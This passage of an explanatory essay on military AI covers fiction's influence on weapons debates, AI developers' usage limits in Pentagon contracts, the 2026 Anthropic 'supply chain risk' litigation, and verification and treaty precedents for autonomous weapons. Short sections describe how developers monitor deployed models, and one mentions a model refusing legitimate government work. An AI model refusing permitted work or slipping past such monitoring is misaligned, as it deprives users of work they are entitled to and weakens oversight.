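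After watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, at Camp David, Reagan wrote in his diary for 10 October 1983 that it "left me greatly depressed". Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with him, says that film reinforced Reagan's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons. But he denies that films changed Reagan's policy, saying Reagan had formed his opinions long before. Weinberg's loyalty to Reagan may bias his account, but the diary entry doesn't show that *The Day After* changed a decision.

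### "Slaughterbots"

AI researchers made their own fiction, the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), to influence governments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, produced it with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. Campaigners showed the film in Geneva that November, during the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, and it quickly drew millions of views online.

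The film begins with a product launch, where a chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians of one party, and later students who had shared a political video. Russell says at the end that the component technologies already exist.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* do what their users want rather than rebelling, and the horror comes from the target profile and the scale of the attacks. The film is therefore much closer than *The Terminator* to the Geneva debate on autonomous weapons, and its drones resemble the weapons that the ICRC most wants to prohibit.

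Paul Scharre, the analyst who had worked with Michael Horowitz on definitions of autonomy, criticised the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He accepted that much of the technology was feasible but thought the plot's assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction and fail to keep them from terrorists, and that nobody would have an effective defence. Russell and three colleagues published a rebuttal in the same magazine a month later.

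Cheap explosive drones have since become far more common than Scharre's scepticism might lead readers to expect. But armies have put up nets and jammers against them, and no attack like the one in the film has occurred. No study seems to have measured whether the film changed any delegate's position, and its audience in Geneva had already come to discuss the weapons.

### What developers say about stories

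Research on fiction's influence on scientists and engineers consists mostly of small interview studies. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining how technology and society might develop together. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* used 14 interviews at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to study influences on career choice.

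These studies show that some technical people think stories matter to them. They can't show how common this is, or whether the same people would have chosen differently without the stories. Neither study focused on weapons. "Ethical thinking" comes closest to the question of what machines should decide, but a novel can help someone think about a problem without determining what they conclude.

Dillon warned on an LSE blog (2022) that claims of direct influence from fiction are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. One familiar claim, which Bankston repeats, is that *Star Trek* inspired the first mobile phone. Martin Cooper, who led the work at Motorola, has since credited the wrist radio in the comic strip *Dick Tracy* instead.

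The physicist Leo Szilard gave the clearest testimony that a story influenced a decision about a weapon. In 1932 he read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes a war with atomic bombs. The next year he realised how a nuclear chain reaction might work, and he later recalled that he kept his patent secret because Wells had shown him what it would mean. This is one man's memory of his own motives, but it links a specific book to a specific decision. The novel may have made him careful about publishing, but by 1939 he was urging the US government to look into atomic weapons, for fear that Germany would build them first, and he helped to start the American bomb project.

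No leading AI developer seems to have publicly said anything as specific about military use. Elon Musk mentioned *The Terminator* in a 2014 television interview about his investments in AI, and in 2017 he signed an open letter asking the UN to protect people from autonomous weapons. He used the film to illustrate a danger but did not say it had led him to his view. There is therefore little direct evidence that fiction has changed what AI developers will let their systems decide. A better test would compare a company's internal arguments before and after someone brought up a story, but companies rarely publish those arguments.

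### Does fiction warn about the wrong machines?

Critics complain that popular stories direct attention to humanoid robots that turn against their makers. The press has done the same. Carpenter looked at coverage of the 2014 meeting in Geneva and found that the Wall Street Journal had illustrated a story headlined "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*. Someone who expects a metal skeleton may pay little attention to a program like Lavender or Maven, which has no body or motives and presents a person with a list. These stories also make it easy to reassure the public, because an official can truthfully say that the military is not building the Terminator without saying how long an officer spends on each name.

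The criticism applies more to the posters than to the stories. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) argued that American films and television portray robots and killing in many different ways, and suspected that uprisings had become the favourite image because people were already uneasy about autonomous killing. In *WarGames*, the danger comes from a failure of decision support, when NORAD officers nearly start a war because they trust what a screen shows them. J. R. R. Tolkien described something similar in *The Lord of the Rings* (1954–55). The ruler Denethor looks into a *palantír*, a seeing-stone that shows him real events. His enemy influences which ones he sees, and he despairs of a war that his side can still win.

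Palantir, the company that makes Maven, is named after the seeing stones in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, and Anduril is named after a sword in the same book. The names don't prove that Tolkien influenced either company's products, but they show that people can love a story and take something from it other than its warning. In an essay quoted on the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the novelist Charles Stross complains more generally of "dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals" by technology billionaires. The examples in the quoted passage include colonies on Mars and habitats in orbit, so they are better evidence about space travel than about weapons.

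The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, may be a stronger military example. Bankston says the science-fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired it. But both belonged to a group that lobbied for missile defence in space, so the influence of their novels is hard to separate from that of their political advice.

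## The rules AI companies set for military use

AI developers' contracts record what they will let armed forces do with their models. A language model can summarise intelligence, plan supply routes or rank targets. A developer that sells one to a military has to decide whether to forbid any of these uses and how it would detect violations. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after a dispute over two bans. Anthropic had been the first company to put a language model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

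### What a developer can enforce on a classified network

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a model. On Anthropic's commercial service, software also screens activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has much less screening and intervention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. If an officer used Claude in a way the policy forbade, Anthropic would probably find out only from the Pentagon or the press.

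OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it could end its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. To detect a breach, OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only on cloud servers, behind filters that it controls and updates, and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances in the work. If this works as described, OpenAI could detect some misuse that Anthropic could not, though its cleared staff presumably couldn't tell the public what they saw.

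A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals remain even on a network the developer cannot see, because a delivered model does not change by itself. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using Anthropic's commercial model, and the company had to help fix the problem. But a model can refuse only what it can recognise. A model asked to label the vehicles in a photograph may be unable to determine whether the answer will go to an analyst or to a missile launcher. The Pentagon also tests each model before approving it, and could reject one that refused too much.

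An AI company can limit its military work by turning down projects, which doesn't require access to a customer's network. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Employees who are hard to replace can also limit military work by refusing to do it. Neither method controls what a customer does with a general-purpose model it already has.

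### The 2015 letter and Google's pledge

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They feared that such weapons would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

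Three years later, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel Project Maven and promise never to build warfare technology. Google was supplying software for the project, which at that time detected vehicles and other objects in drone footage. The letter, quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), began with the employees' belief that "Google should not be in the business of war".

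Google let its Project Maven contract lapse, and the project continued without the company. In June 2018, Google published AI principles that gave its staff less than they had asked for. It pledged not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Because Google had made the pledge voluntarily, it could drop it without anyone else's consent.

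A second staff protest at Google failed. On 27 April 2026, more than 580 employees signed a letter urging the company's chief executive to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already made similar deals, so if Google had refused, it would have lost business and the Pentagon would still have had other models to use.

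### Anthropic's two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

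That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In a January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

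Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He didn't object to them in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current models too unreliable to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve the models' reliability.

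On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was narrower, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts. US forces reportedly used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began the day after the ban.

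### Two laws and two rulings

The government relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

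The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, dated three days after the announcements on social media. Michael warned in it of hidden backdoors, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

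The second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this law, and on 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

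The two definitions explain how the courts could reach opposite results on whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority in Washington found that officials had acted because the company refused a contract term.

The appeals ruling also creates a problem for other developers because the court treated training as manipulation, and training is the main technical limit that still works on a network they cannot see.

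On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision seems to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbidding contractors to use it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

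### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, and has published the main clauses. Google's contract is classified, and its terms are known only from press reports such as The Next Web's and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Some of these terms come from a single anonymous source, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

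| Subject | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | The model "will not be used to independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | The model "should not be used for" them, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
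| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
| If the company objects | It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms | It has no veto over how the government uses the model |

OpenAI's clause is worded more firmly, but its scope depends on the government's own rules. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, it is hard to name a weapon that the clause clearly forbids. In the same post, OpenAI announced a much broader "red line" against any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

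OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in today's laws and policies even if the government later changes them. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude from the published wording and a long line of Supreme Court cases that it apparently does not. The wording gives their conclusion some support, since it cites the directive's 2023 date in a sentence about testing but includes no date in the clause on human control. The missing date matters because Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

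OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, since it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A drone that flies without a radio link would need one, but a drone with a working link could send pictures to a server and attack whatever the model picked out. OpenAI's filters and staff would then have to catch the misuse.

Google's clause mentions target selection and does not depend on Pentagon policy. However, "should not" sounds more like advice than a prohibition, and the reported text does not define "appropriate". Read literally, the clause would also allow domestic mass surveillance under appropriate human oversight. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as the more permissive of the two.

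### Who should set the limits?

Both sides accept that a company may decline to sell to the Pentagon and that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. They disagree over whether a supplier may attach conditions to a product the armed forces have come to depend on.

The developers' best argument is that they know their own models. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess the military. An engine maker would similarly refuse to sell an engine for flights that its tests showed to be unsafe. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court, warning of the risks of lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight (Briseño, 2026, *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*).

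The government's best argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a supplier's permission, yet Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the exceptions.

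Anthropic answers that limits agreed in advance do not give it a veto over operations, which Amodei accepts are the military's business. The company cannot switch Claude off, and the Pentagon had worked within the same limits for two years. The phone call would have added to the permitted uses rather than interrupted one already allowed. Still, a commander in an unforeseen emergency would have had to ask the company for permission for any use outside the limits.

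The government can answer the argument from knowledge by pointing out that the Pentagon tests the models itself, for missions the developer may never see. Reliability also fully explains only one of the exceptions. Amodei opposed mass domestic surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and he acknowledged that some of it may currently be legal. His objection is a political judgement, and elected legislators have a better claim than a company to make that judgement for the country. Developers can reply that Congress has not yet made it, and that declining to take part in something doesn't prevent the government from doing it by other means.

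The government has a strong case against a supplier that could secretly change a model during a war, but a much weaker one against an openly stated condition, which the Pentagon can reject by ending the contract. An article in Lawfare grants that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability, but finds that the designation exceeded what the law authorises. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a broader objection that seventeen former officials made in October. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

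### Do the exceptions cover a model that ranks targets?

Suppose a model ranks possible targets and an officer approves them one by one, with little time for each. Anthropic's exception does not apply, because Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. OpenAI's clause does not apply either, because the officer's approval means the model is not directing a weapon "independently". Google's clause is the only one that mentions target selection, but the Pentagon could argue that the officer provides appropriate oversight.

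There are good reasons to leave a model that ranks targets for an officer out of a ban on autonomous weapons. The officer can refuse any target, and a ban broad enough to cover ranked lists might also cover much ordinary intelligence analysis, which Anthropic is willing to support. NOTUS reports that models like Claude and ChatGPT can already help troops identify likely targets in conflicts such as the war in Iran.

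But Amodei's argument about reliability also applies to ranking targets. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, the safety of its ranked list depends on an officer catching its mistakes, and people often miss such mistakes when they have little time or no independent information to check the list against. His reasoning therefore supports a wider exception than the one Anthropic kept.

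A wider exception might require a minimum time for each target, or evidence that did not come from the model. Anthropic could not verify compliance, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The Pentagon could also argue more convincingly that a supplier was interfering in its operations, since Anthropic would be setting rules for how officers do their work.

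## How voluntary commitments compare with binding rules

A company's limits on military use last only as long as the company keeps them and the customer accepts them. Governments have made many other commitments about AI in war. Whether a commitment is voluntary or binding is a poor guide to how strict it is, because an internal policy can require far more than a treaty. It is more useful to ask whom a commitment binds, what conduct it requires or prohibits, who can change it and how fast, how anyone would discover a breach, and what the consequences would be.

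| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it fixes | Who can change it, and how fast | How a breach would come to light | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy, such as Google's 2018 pledge | The company | What it will not build or sell | The company, overnight | Staff or the press | Bad publicity, resignations |
| Contract, such as OpenAI's | The company and the Pentagon | Permitted uses | Both together; either may be able to end it | The company's filters and staff, if it runs the model itself | Termination or a lawsuit |
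| Military directive, such as 3000.09 | The US armed forces | A standard of judgment, tests, senior review | The Pentagon, within weeks; waivers are faster | Internal checks, reports to Congress | Discipline, a halted programme |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law | General good practice | Each state for itself, at once | Whatever states choose to publish | Criticism |
| Statute, such as the Senate's draft | The US government | Judgment, fail-safes, records | Congress, usually over months or years | Congressional oversight, auditors | Lost funding, perhaps a court case |
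| Existing IHL | Every party to an armed conflict | Distinction, proportionality, precaution | States together, over decades | Journalists, UN inquiries, courts | Reparations, war crimes trials |
| Possible CCW protocol | States that join it | Not yet agreed | Members by consensus; one can leave on a year's notice | Not yet agreed | State responsibility, and any penalties the text adds |

The directive covers autonomous weapons in far more detail than the others, but President Trump could order the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days. International humanitarian law binds everyone who fights, but does not specify when a person has to judge an attack. A state that replaced a strict internal policy with a weak treaty could end up with less control over its weapons.

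Breaches are hard to detect under nearly every arrangement in the table. OpenAI's is unusual because people outside the military can watch the system in use, but a supplier that objects to what it sees risks losing its government agreements. According to the law firm Crowell (2026), Trump's memorandum of June 2026 tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy.

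### The American declaration

The first version of the US State Department's declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, included a provision on nuclear weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The final text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, came out that November and omitted the provision.

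The declaration lists ten measures. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI, and militaries should train users to guard against automation bias and should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None requires a person to approve an attack or rules out a type of weapon. Documentation has to be open to audit, but only by a state's own defence personnel. Endorsing states promise to give the public "appropriate information" about what they have done.

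Fifty-four states had endorsed the declaration by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The Blaze listed China, Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the states that had not endorsed it. The declaration's status under the Trump administration is unclear.

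CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) called the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus, while the German research institute GIGA considers such voluntary measures clearly insufficient. The United States had to change very little to comply, because the Pentagon's own directive already required most of what the declaration asks for on weapons. The declaration may have been more useful to smaller armed forces that had no policy at all. Neither case shows whether a government would respect it if doing so meant a real military disadvantage.

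### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

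RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the figures for the first two summits. At A Coruña in February 2026, 85 states attended but only 35 signed the declaration at the time. By July, the list of signatories in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine. The two largest military powers, the United States and China, are not on it, nor are Russia, India and Israel.

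REAIM (2026) asks militaries to take some practical steps: keep audit trails, report incidents and set out clear chains of command. It also covers decision-support software, which most rules on autonomous weapons leave out. It calls for such software to support human judgement without replacing it, and for the degree of human involvement to take account of training and fatigue. But it invites states to do these things rather than requiring them to, and they need share information only where that is consistent with national security.

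Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies (*China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*, Asia Financial). Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe, so this does not prove that the added detail caused the fall in support. Still, the fall is a bad sign for hopes that voluntary texts will become steadily more specific. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. In February, RSIS found no indication of whether there would be a fourth summit.

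### A drone that passes inspection

A binding rule could ease that fear if each side could check that the other was complying. Nuclear inspectors have solved a similar problem. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that no comparable test exists for AI.

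Suppose a treaty requires a person to control every attack, and an inspector visits a base that declares 200 remotely flown drones.

1. The inspector examines one and finds a camera, a radio, a computer and a warhead. An operator needs the camera and radio to fly it, and the computer may only help with navigation. An autonomous drone could contain exactly the same parts.
2. The inspector asks to read the software. The host refuses, because the code would reveal how the weapon works and perhaps how to defeat it.
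3. Even if the host agrees and the code is clean, technicians can install a different version that evening. On some drones they may not need to, since autonomy can be just a setting, as Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out.

The physicist Jürgen Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself (Altmann 2024, in *Verification Is Possible*). A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. However, too many countries already own such drones.

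Inspections might still detect a large programme. Gubrud and Altmann argued in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That is plausible for a swarm built to attack warships, but less so for a small drone with a computer module that anyone can buy. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

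### Checking the attack afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking how a state had used its weapons instead of what the weapons could do. Their scheme relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

1. The control station and the weapon each record the attack. The station's record includes what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
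2. A program computes a hash of each record, and a tamper-proof device stores it with the time.
3. A treaty organisation collects the hashes, which tell it nothing about the operation. The state keeps the recordings.
4. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks at random, or because they look suspicious, and asks for the recordings. It computes the hashes again to see whether anyone has altered them.

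If the operator gave the order at 14:03:10 and the weapon fired at 14:03:12, the record is consistent with human control, whereas a weapon that fired at 14:03:08 acted before the order. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks.

Random checks could detect even rare violations. If a state logged 10,000 drone attacks and nobody had ordered 1% of them, an organisation that checked 300 random records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300). But it would have no chance if the state had carried out the unordered attacks with drones it had never registered. According to Kallenborn, Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones, so a few thousand unregistered ones would be easy to hide.

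A valid record proves only that someone gave a command and perhaps how long they took. If the Israeli army had kept sealed recordings of its Lavender approvals, investigators could check whether officers really spent about 20 seconds on each name. A treaty would still have to define how much attention is enough.

Weapons that destroy themselves pose another difficulty. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station before impact, but jamming could prevent this. He accepts that the scheme needs testing and that researchers must study how states might cheat. The scheme also suits a rule requiring human control of every attack better than it suits the ICRC's proposal, which would still permit some autonomous attacks on military objects. Under that proposal, the record would have to show what the weapon hit as well as who ordered the attack.

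Without sealed logs, investigators depend on wreckage and the weapons' behaviour. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for swarms too large for the available operators to control. A captured drone that cannot receive commands is strong evidence of autonomy, as in the Zaporizhzhia case, but investigators there could read the drone's computer module, which a more careful army would have encrypted. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack.

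Incident reports depend on honesty, so they help an army that wants to find its own faults but will not expose one that is cheating. Buyers may have more leverage than inspectors because they can refuse to pay. Writing on allAfrica, Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies proposes that governments require suppliers to disclose a weapon's targeting functions and test results, and reassess the weapon after software changes.

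### Blinding lasers: compliance without inspectors

Some bans work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann cite the ban on blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though it has no compliance measures. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* dates from 1995 and entered into force in 1998. Its 109 parties include the United States, Russia and China, so a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can include the main military powers.

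In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later the conference adopted the protocol with American support. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* explains that the protocol allows lasers aimed at optical equipment. It bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

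These weapons were nearly on sale at the time. A post on the ICRC's law blog (ICRC, 2019) argues that this helped the campaign because states could no longer treat the danger as remote. The arrival of autonomous drones could have the same effect, although armies have started to rely on some of their functions.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the laser protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Lawfare calls it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, but doubts that it is a good precedent. That doubt seems justified, because armies hardly needed the weapon they gave up, many people found it horrifying, and armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators. Giving up autonomous weapons could mean losing drones that work under jamming. The laser ban shows that states may obey a rule nobody enforces when they lose little by obeying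 it.

### Landmines: stigma and exit

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty required its members to give up a weapon that many of them used. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Members must report their stocks of anti-personnel mines and punish violations at home, and a network of non-governmental organisations monitors compliance. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. A ban on targeting software would be harder to verify than the destruction of mines, because deleting one copy of a program does not show that the others are gone.

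The treaty banning anti-personnel mines may have influenced some states outside it. The United States has hardly used these mines since the 1991 Gulf War, though it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed. Russia, however, has laid vast numbers of them in Ukraine. Stigma seems to work best on governments that care what their critics think.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. All five cited the threat from Russia. Withdrawal takes six months, so Poland, the last to leave, was out by late February 2026. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. A state that is at war when its six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing, though the text does not provide for suspension.

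Binding rules can therefore fail for the same reason as voluntary ones, when a government decides that they have become too dangerous to keep. But all five governments that left the treaty had to win a vote in parliament and then wait half a year. US policy on anti-personnel mines changed far more easily because presidents didn't need a vote in Congress. President Obama restricted the mines in 2014, President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and President Biden restored most of them in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

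### A treaty without the main military powers

Suppose 100 states agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people, while the United States, Russia, China and Israel stay out. Many of the 100 would be giving up weapons they had no plans to build. The ban would not make a soldier facing Russian drones any safer, and a member bordering Russia might withdraw, as the Baltic states did from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

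A treaty could affect the weapons market even if some military powers did not join. If it banned transfers, manufacturers would lose customers and perhaps suppliers of parts. States that had not joined might also have to keep their weapons within members' rules during joint operations with them. These pressures helped shrink the trade in landmines. They would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons, because an army can buy an ordinary drone and add the software itself.

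The CCW talks, now extended for two years, include the main powers. But they work by consensus, so the result is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator, as the Associated Press notes in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV). A protocol that every major power accepted might add little to existing law, while a stricter treaty might include none of them.

The United States favours voluntary guidelines over binding rules, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Guidelines are quicker to write and easier to update, which matters for software, but they have a poor record under pressure. Google dropped its weapons pledge after less than seven years, as competition in AI grew, and the United States stopped endorsing the REAIM documents after two summits. By contrast, the five European states that left the mine treaty did so after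 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and most other members remain in it.

### When norms become law

A voluntary norm can develop into a binding one, but the binding rule can still fail if cheating is both valuable and hard to detect. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons for the United States. Less than three years later, governments signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which was easier to hide because the convention had no inspections.

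A norm can also become customary law, though a state that persistently objects while the custom is forming can avoid being bound by it. Legislatures can write a norm into statute, as the Senate's draft would do with the Pentagon's standard of human judgment.

Human control over nuclear launch looks like the best candidate for a binding rule, because most nuclear-armed states have already promised some version of it and would give up little by making it law. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process recommended a legally binding agreement on this, but RSIS notes that the 2026 summit document left it out. A binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be harder to achieve, because militaries may be moving toward using them.

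Record-keeping could become a binding rule sooner than a ban could, since it doesn't require states to give up any weapons. Altmann suggests that states could start using sealed logs before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A government that did so would have evidence to offer if an enemy falsely accused it of letting a machine choose whom to kill.
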